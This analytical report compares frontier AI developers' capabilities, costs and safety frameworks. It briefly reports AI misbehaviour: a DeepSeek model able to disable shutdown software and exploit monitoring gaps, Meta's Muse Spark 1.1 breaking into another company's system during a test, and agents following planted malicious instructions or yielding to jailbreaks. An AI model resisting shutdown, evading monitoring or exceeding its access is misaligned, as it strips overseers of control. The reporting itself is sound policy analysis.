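The evidence for these savings is good because outsiders can inspect the weights. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek reports 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, which gives:

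6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4×10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4.0×10^24 for R1, both below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1×10^25, about five times as much as for R1, which scored 13.5 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's reasoning model of February 2025, took about eight times as much compute as R1 and scored two points higher than R1. The number of tokens is the only input to these estimates that outsiders cannot check.

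**Reinforcement learning.** R1 began as the base version of V3. DeepSeek gave it problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made the better answers more likely. In an experimental version that added only this training to the base model, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on Epoch AI's index and took less than 20% more compute to train. OpenAI's o1-mini had brought a jump of the same size. Other groups soon reproduced the effect on small models, so the evidence for this part of DeepSeek's account doesn't come only from DeepSeek.

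**Alleged distillation.** The House select committee considered it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. According to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, and used those models to grade answers and filter training data. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI is notorious for taking web content without permission. This weakens OpenAI's standing to complain, but it doesn't affect whether the accusation is true.

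Anthropic made its own accusation in 2026. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* says Google and xAI have also reported such attacks. The institute is an advocacy group, and the companies compete with the developers they accuse. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 says the company trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

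DeepSeek therefore probably did some training on rivals' outputs, at least indirectly, but nobody has published evidence of how many points this added to its scores. Such training can't account for the whole jump from V3 to R1, because the reinforcement learning works without a teacher model. Blocking access has also proved difficult. ASIS International reports a congressional finding that after American companies tightened their controls, Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad.

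### What the training cost leaves out

Many news reports said that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from the V3 technical report, which multiplies 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report says this excludes earlier research and trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the later training that turned V3 into R1.

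The $6 million figure is plausible as the cost of one final training run. A new company would have to spend more than that to match DeepSeek, because it would first need the cluster, the engineers and several years of experiments. A planner who assumed that $6 million was enough to enter the field would expect far more newcomers than have appeared.

### Promises and tests

DeepSeek made a safety pledge in December 2024, the month it first entered the frontier group. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments that month, under a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix vulnerabilities promptly. An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse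 of AI "in frontier fields".

These commitments are less specific than a safety framework. The clauses Zhang and colleagues quote set no capability threshold at which a developer must add protections or hold a model back. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have written a detailed Chinese framework of that kind, with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, but as an example for developers to adopt. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without disclosing the evaluations. Chinese law requires a security assessment before a public launch, but Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

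NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models from 2025. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. NIST's announcement opens with the US commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", so the agency is not a neutral party.

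But Chinese testers have found problems too. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes a Chinese safety group's tests of a later model. The group found that the model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

DeepSeek has also begun to pay for outside scrutiny. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to review or veto the findings. This is a real advance on undisclosed internal tests, but the assessment appeared on 26 November, 15 weeks after the model's release, so the public could not consult it before deciding whether to use the model.

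### Why released weights are hard to oversee

A developer can't recall open weights, so its later corrections and safeguards reach only the copies it runs itself. DeepSeek has promised to fix vulnerabilities, and those fixes can improve its next release, but anyone who downloaded the last one can keep using it unchanged.

They can also remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China, puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Someone has already posted a copy of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash with the safeguards removed. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) found that on one set of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 98 to one in the altered copy, with no loss on its capability tests.

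The committees' report, which their Republican chairmen published in November 2026, examines how American companies use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main findings:

- *Airbnb* runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- *DoorDash*, the delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It would need six months to replace one of them but could drop most of the others almost at once.
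- *Anysphere*, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the original.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them, so a regulator can't trace the models through payments or impose conditions through a supplier's contract. Government bans have a similar problem. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, including other companies' products that contain them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Private use remains legal. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that it is unclear how the order applies to adapted versions of DeepSeek's models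 or to models trained on their outputs.

The chairmen also connect open weights to actual attacks. They cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. They also argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, because an American developer found that a model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Barry measures a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On either estimate, defenders have about half a year between when a capability first appears at a closed developer and when it is released to everyone.

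### The case for open release

Openness makes independent testing easier. CAISI ran V4-Pro on rented chips and could check DeepSeek's claims without the company's permission. A closed developer can decide who gets access and on what terms. A business that runs an open model on its own servers also avoids sending customer data to the developer. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of data going directly to China.

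Low prices and the freedom to adapt a model also matter. In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which open release brings in users, whose use leads to improvements that bring in more users. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the House inquiry political and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

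The chairmen don't reject openness either. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This would reduce dependence on China but not solve the oversight problem, since nobody could recall an American model's weights either. The benefits of open release are strongest for models whose worst misuse is tolerable. More dangerous models have to be tested before release, because safeguards added later won't reach existing copies.

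### Signs in 2023 and signs now

Two young Chinese developers released models on 2 November 2023. Yi-34B, from 01.AI, scored 117.04, the best result for any Chinese model in Epoch AI's 2023 data, and DeepSeek Coder scored 95.57. DeepSeek Coder was a specialist programming model, so a general index understates its ability, but a planner ranking newcomers by score would still have wrongly picked 01.AI, which has no model in the data for 2025 or 2026.

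High-Flyer's resources were a better guide. By the spring of 2023 it had thousands of advanced chips, engineers used to large clusters, its own money and a public plan to work on general AI. Judging developers by their resources would also have raised some false alarms. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had money and computing power too, but its Falcon models never reached the frontier group. A planner could reasonably have put DeepSeek on a list of developers to watch in 2023, but could not have forecast R1.

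The evidence became much stronger in May 2024, eight months before R1, when V2 scored higher than any earlier open-weight model in the data. Two months before R1, R1-Lite showed that DeepSeek could build reasoning models.

Some outsiders now show the same kind of rapid improvement. Moonshot's best score rose 16.8 points between July 2025 and July 2026, faster than the frontier's usual 14 points a year, and has already passed DeepSeek's August score. Z.ai gained 10.7 points in less than nine months, also slightly faster than the frontier. MiniMax gained only one point between February and June 2026. By this measure, Moonshot and Z.ai deserve the closest attention.

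Chip purchases were the clearest sign in High-Flyer's case, but they are now a less reliable warning of a newcomer. Anysphere built Composer 2 on Moonshot's base model instead of training its own. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list for buyers the models a product contains. This would expose companies like Anysphere only once they have a product to sell.

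## xAI, Meta and other well-funded American entrants

xAI and Meta have each come within about a point of first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but neither has led it. xAI launched in 2023 and took two years to get that close. Meta had been doing AI research for more than a decade when it almost caught the leader in July 2024. It then fell far behind and rebuilt its AI division. The table shows lags calculated as before from Epoch AI's scores.

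| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Leader that day | Gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-2 | 12 Dec 2024 | 130.76 | o1-mini, 136.64 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 9 Apr 2025 | 139.07 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | 146.91 | o3-pro, 147.51 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17 Feb 2026 | 152.09 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
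| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 Jul 2026 | 153.90 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 Aug 2026 | 156.15 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 Jul 2024 | 128.97 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 6 Apr 2025 | 133.03 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | 11.6 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | 152.56 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
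| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 Aug 2026 | 155.16 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 7.3 | 5.9 |

In the 13 months after Grok 4's release, xAI's best score rose by 9 points, while the leading score rose by 15. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Meta's best score rose by 19.5 points and the leading score by 13.9, but Meta then fell slightly further behind. By August 2026, xAI and Meta were one point apart, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

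### xAI's data centres and the merger with SpaceX

xAI's main strength was the speed at which it built. Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* reports that the company put up Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors, in 122 days, where three to four years is typical. It doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, to 20 times as many as in High-Flyer's cluster. For the next site, Colossus 2, Sacra gives a figure of more than 550,000 newer processors and at least $20 billion in committed capital.

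xAI's own sales could not pay for this. In February 2026 The Decoder cited a Bloomberg estimate that xAI was using up about $1 billion a month, and a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies in which 78% used OpenAI, 44% used Anthropic and xAI did not register. Musk's other businesses filled part of the gap. According to Fortune (2026), Tesla put $2 billion into xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) adds that xAI owed billions of dollars and that much of its revenue came from other Musk companies.

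SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI that month. xAI had already merged with the social network X in 2025, so the AI business described in SpaceX's stock market prospectus, the *S-1/A*, includes X as well as Grok and the data centres. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI.

The merger also gave outsiders a much better view of xAI's finances, because a company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts. In 2025 the AI business lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to a press report on the filing, *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). It spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital goods that year, which alone exceeds Bloomberg's estimate of $1 billion a month. It spent another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* shows SpaceX's cash falling from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion over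 those three months.

In May 2026 SpaceX began renting Anthropic some of the data centre capacity that xAI had built to catch up with the leading labs. The price is $1.25 billion a month, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, or $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's whole AI business earned in 2025. The agreement runs through May 2029, according to a passage of the filing quoted in cachecow's discussion thread *SpaceX S-1*. Anthropic took first place on the index with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, too soon after the deal for the rented chips to explain much of the model's score. Anthropic's later models could benefit more.

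SpaceX also bought Cursor, the programming tool whose maker had built a model on Moonshot's weights. Grok 4.5 was the first model that xAI trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later, and the company presented it as equal to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). Epoch AI's data contradict this, because the 90% interval for Grok 4.6 ends at 158.27, below the lower bound of either rival's interval.

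Since the merger, a new owner decides whether to keep xAI's safety promises. The prospectus shows that the legal entity also changed, from X.AI Holdings Corp. to X.AI Holdings LLC. A buyer normally takes on a company's contracts, but a voluntary safety policy isn't a contract.

### Meta's fall and return

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and released the weights for free. Nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick scored almost seven points below R1 from DeepSeek, a company that had started out by copying Llama's design. Llama 4 put Meta back in the frontier group for six days under the seven-month rule.

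Most of that gap came from reasoning training, a newer method that Meta had missed. Maverick was 11.6 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning training, was seven points behind Gemini. Maverick was another 4.6 points below GPT-4.5, so Meta was also behind on the older kind of model.

Meta responded in the summer of 2025 by spending heavily on hiring. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. The press reported that it offered individual researchers $100 million or more. Its capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, over five times what xAI spent that year, though Meta's figure also covers data centres for its social networks and advertising.

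According to Fortune's (2026) report on Muse Spark, the new team spent nine months rebuilding the model design, training methods and data selection. Meta says the new approach matches Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Nobody outside Meta can check that ratio, but Muse Spark's score shows that the rebuild worked. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, unlike Llama's.

Meta then released two more model families. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes the October family, which is for personal and professional agents, and *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a cheaper one from November. Epoch AI's September data include neither, so they can't show whether Meta has come closer to the lead since August.

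### Why money was not enough

Owning more computing power has not guaranteed a higher rank. Sacra ranks xAI second among AI developers in the computing power it owns, behind only Google. In August 2026, however, xAI was sixth by score, below Moonshot and Alibaba, which American export rules keep from buying Nvidia's best chips. GPT-5 had already beaten xAI's Grok 4 with far less training compute. If Meta could match Maverick's performance with a tenth of the compute, as it claimed about Muse Spark, a shortage of chips was not its problem in 2025.

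Chips are also the part of a leader's position that a rich company can buy fastest. Learning to use them takes longer, because much of that knowledge comes from unpublished failed experiments. Meta gained some of that knowledge by hiring researchers and still needed nine months to produce a model.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, shortly before Claude 3 Opus took first place, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A newcomer with $10 billion could have outspent Anthropic many times over in 2023, but could now match its spending for only about three months. Anthropic can also cover more of its spending from sales. According to the press report on SpaceX's filing, Anthropic's expected revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, more than three times the combined revenue of xAI and X in all of 2025.

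A lack of customers can't be the whole explanation, since Meta's advertising business is very profitable and Meta has not led either. Both companies may have spent too little time at the frontier. xAI's progress was also uneven, with Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scoring three points less than Grok 4.20 had in February. Grok 4 fell 0.6 points short of the lead, which is within the uncertainty of the scores, so the record doesn't establish a fixed limit on what money can do.

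Developers close to the frontier matter for safety plans even if they never lead, because a developer six months behind can build most of what the leader can. xAI started from nothing and got that close in two years.

### Who may come next

Amazon is the clearest case of a rich company that stayed behind. Its Nova Pro model scored 123.85 in December 2024, below GPT-4's score from almost 21 months earlier, in March 2023. Even the top of Nova Pro's uncertainty interval is ten points below the leading model's score that day. Amazon released another model, Ergo, in December 2026, too late for the September data. Amazon has less need than Meta to reach the frontier itself because it also rents computing power to Anthropic.

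Researchers who leave the leading laboratories start with knowledge that Meta had to buy. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025, and its Inkling models appeared 17 months later, in July 2026. The smaller model scored higher, at 150.17, which was 12 points and 9.2 months behind the leader. xAI had been only three months behind with Grok-2, 17 months after its own public launch. On that comparison Thinking Machines has started more slowly, though the frontier was moving faster and a single release is little evidence of the company's rate of improvement.

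Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The company wants to automate the cycle of experiments in science and engineering, but it has released nothing yet. Alphabet, Google's parent, has invested and will supply computing power for at least the first year.

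Of these three, Discovery Loop would be the hardest to spot from outside. It owns no large data centre, and a company that uses its models to run experiments may never need to sell the models to the public. It could do frontier work without appearing on the index. Alphabet would know more about Discovery Loop's chip use than any regulator does.

### When the safety frameworks appeared

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, more than six months after releasing Llama 3.1-405B. xAI published a draft the same month, two months after the Grok-2 release listed in the table, and said it would finish the framework within three months. It published the final version in August 2025, six weeks after releasing Grok 4. Both companies therefore reached the frontier group before telling the public how they would handle dangerous capabilities.

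Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the new version adds loss of control to the existing risks of chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and commits Meta to reporting test results for each frontier release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also commits it to publishing a description of how each model should behave and, where appropriate, giving the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Because Meta released the framework and the model together, outsiders had no chance to comment on the framework before Meta applied it.

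Under the new framework, staff first test a version of the model without safeguards and assign it a risk level. If that level is too high, they add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. Wang, the chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him, then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards. Wang is therefore responsible both for catching up with the leaders and for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

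Meta has already applied this process to a more dangerous model. Meta (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold before safeguards. The company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model in July. According to Nolan, a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access during a cybersecurity test, and it broke into another company's system and made changes there. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar breaches earlier.

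### How independent graders scored them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Seven reviewers graded the companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table adds the year each company was founded and, for the Google and Alibaba units, the year the unit was founded.

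| Company | Founded | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 2004 | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | 2023 | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 2023 | not graded | F | 0.33 |

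Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Reviewers praised its analysis of how people might misuse a model and its payments to outsiders who find flaws. But they found that Meta had weakened an earlier commitment to pause, had not disclosed its thresholds and gave its board no power over releases.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers saw some useful thresholds in its framework but no procedure that ties crossing one to a decision about release, and no named person or body with the authority to decide. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI also failed the category for current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors and to undress people in photographs.

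These grades depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do. Companies choose what to publish, and the institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Meta answered the institute's 2026 survey and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios also notes that several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk. The 2026 edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of xAI's fall.

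### Is newness the reason?

All three companies with failing grades were founded in 2023, which looks like good evidence that young companies have weaker safety practice. A plausible explanation is that a start-up trying to catch up hires people to train models first, and can reach the frontier before hiring anyone to write a safety framework. xAI's late framework fits this explanation, but Meta's was also late, and Meta was not a start-up.

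The rest of the table suggests that inexperience isn't the main cause. Among the top four companies, each younger one scored higher than each older one. Anthropic is only two years older than xAI, and it published its first framework in September 2023, five months before it first led the index. Meta, the oldest, failed in the institute's 2024 edition, according to the forum summary *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. If inexperience were the main cause, grades should also improve as companies age, but xAI's got worse in the months when Meta's improved.

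Management's priorities explain these companies' safety records better than their age does. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic largely over safety, so it had safety staff from the start. Meta's practice improved when new managers rebuilt its AI division and wrote a new framework. At xAI, Musk promoted Grok from the beginning as "truth seeking" and rebellious, according to Fortune's report on the merger, and some countries later blocked it over sexualised images. A company's newness probably affects how late its framework appears, but is a poor guide to how good the framework will be or whether the company will follow it.

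Older companies have also backed away from safety commitments. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. In a July 2026 test of safeguards, a newer company and an older one both did poorly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers broke the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

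The companies have said little about their grades. xAI answered press questions about the December 2025 edition with what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies." Meta has said publicly that its tests of Muse Spark found strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, and that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a loss-of-control risk.

Mistral, which came last, argued to Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. Open release does seem to matter. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a comparison of models working as autonomous agents in which open-weight models did worst. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish weights, so open release may explain some of the apparent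 effect of the companies' youth on their grades. But Mistral has not published a safety framework, which it could do without closing its models.

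## State-backed developers and the Seoul commitments

Mistral promised a safety framework in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. American, Chinese and Gulf developers signed the same pledge. Several of them depend on a government for money, computing power or customers, so a safety plan that relies on their promises also relies on what those governments want.

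### Forms of state backing

A government can own a developer, invest in it through a state fund, pay for its computing power or guarantee it customers. The main cases combine these in different ways.

| Developer | Ownership | Main state support | Best ECI score to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII), Abu Dhabi | Government | Research budget | 111.73 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund | Capital and data centres | none |
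| G42, Abu Dhabi | State fund Mubadala, Microsoft and others | Capital and government contracts | none |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Beijing | Stock market investors, founders, private and state funds | Capital | 152.02 |
| South Korea's national programme | Private companies | Computing power and data | none |

"None" means that Epoch AI's September 2026 data include no model from that developer. Humain, for instance, offers Arabic-language models called ALLaM.

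Gulf states have very close ties to their developers. Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain, and G42's chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Z.ai's ties are looser. Caixin Global (2025) describes it as a start-up that began at Tsinghua University in 2019. It raised more than 8.3 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. The broker Webull includes state-owned capital among Z.ai's investors, and state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu supplied about 1.8 billion yuan of the total in March 2025. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents the listing as a success for the city.

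South Korea runs a contest to build national AI models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams and gave them chips and data, with regular evaluations to reduce the number of teams. In January 2026 it dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud, the latter partly because its model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remained after that round.

### How near they came

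TII released Falcon-180B on 6 September 2023. It scored 111.73, which was 14.5 points below GPT-4 and slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models in the GPT-3.5 family had powered ChatGPT since November 2022, so Falcon-180B was probably at least nine months behind. TII's next model in the data, Falcon 2 11B, was smaller and scored 109.07 in May 2024, 18.5 points behind the leader. The data include no later TII model.

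Z.ai came much closer. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and the same lag calculation as before.

| Model | Release | ECI | Leader that day | Gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 30 Sep 2025 | 141.29 | GPT-5, 150.00 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 Dec 2025 | 143.94 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.07 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11 Feb 2026 | 146.20 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 150.85 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
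| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun 2026 | 152.02 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 | 10.5 | 6.9 |

GLM-5.1 brought Z.ai into the frontier group on 7 April 2026. Z.ai dropped out on 18 June, two days after it released GLM-5.2, because Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.06 was by then seven months old. The 90% interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 150.20 to 154.01, so Z.ai may have stayed in the group about three weeks longer.

The US government's testers reached a similar estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5. It scored 99% on one set of competition mathematics problems, almost the same as GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro had also done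 well on familiar tests and much worse on private ones.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspect Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to the claim. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 only 19 days before GLM-5.2 came out, which left little time to train on Opus 4.8's answers. GPT-5.5 had been available for almost eight weeks.

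In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has no general score in the September data. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, beating both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a second test, which involved building working attacks. Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking skill, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, is a better guide than the CyberGym score alone.

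### Why state money has produced followers

Computing power was not what held TII back. Falcon-180B has 180 billion parameters, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate of its training compute is:

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

By the same formula, Meta's Llama 2-70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, less than a quarter of Falcon-180B's compute, and scored 113.57. DeepSeek's V3 took slightly less compute than Falcon-180B and scored 21 points more, though it drew on 15 more months of research. Three weeks after Falcon-180B's release, Mistral matched it with a 7-billion-parameter model.

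State ownership does not seem to explain Falcon-180B's inefficiency. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also a state-backed institute, released InternLM-20B in the same month, and that model scored 111.67 with a ninth of Falcon-180B's parameters. TII, which developed Falcon-180B, probably had worse data and training methods.

Money is a tighter limit for Z.ai. Everything it raised before its listing would have paid for about 11 days of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2025 it lost 2.36 billion yuan, 12 times its revenue, and Caixin Global attributes much of the cost to computing. CAISI puts its revenue for all of 2025 at $105 million, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The United States has also restricted exports to the company since January 2025.

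Some governments are not trying to lead. South Korea's programme set out to reach at least 95% of the performance of the best recent models, so a team can meet the target while staying behind. G42 and Humain put much of their effort into data centres that American companies will use. MGX, an investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded, owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Data centres and investments like these can give a government income from AI and access to good models without training a frontier model of its own.

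Five cases are too few to show that state backing itself is a handicap. Moonshot and Alibaba are private companies, face the same American chip controls and also trail the leaders. The two well-funded American entrants, xAI and Meta, have never led either. Z.ai, the state-backed developer that came closest to the lead, is also the one that has to satisfy private investors, but it differs from the Gulf developers in other ways, including its access to Chinese researchers.

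Z.ai's new access to capital could change its position. Its market value rose from $7 billion at its listing to $65 billion in July 2026. At that valuation, selling new shares worth 5% of the company would bring in over $3 billion, more than twice what it had raised in all its private rounds.

A government could also pool resources that companies now divide. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Nations panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If five American developers split the American share equally, each would have 15%, as much as a single Chinese developer with access to all of China's. The comparison is crude because companies use many of these machines for other work, but it suggests that pooling could do more for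 a state-backed developer than another investment round. All other countries together have only about 10%, so the Gulf states and South Korea would still need far more chips.

### What the signatories promised

Britain and South Korea announced the pledge on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories, including Zhipu, TII and G42 as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasises that Chinese and Emirati companies had accepted the same terms as American ones. The Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia signed later.

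The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, describes a procedure that each signatory should follow:

1. Assess the severe risks of a model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, explain the choice, and monitor how close the model comes.
3. Say in advance which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds.
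4. Continue only if the remaining risk stays below them. In the extreme case, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

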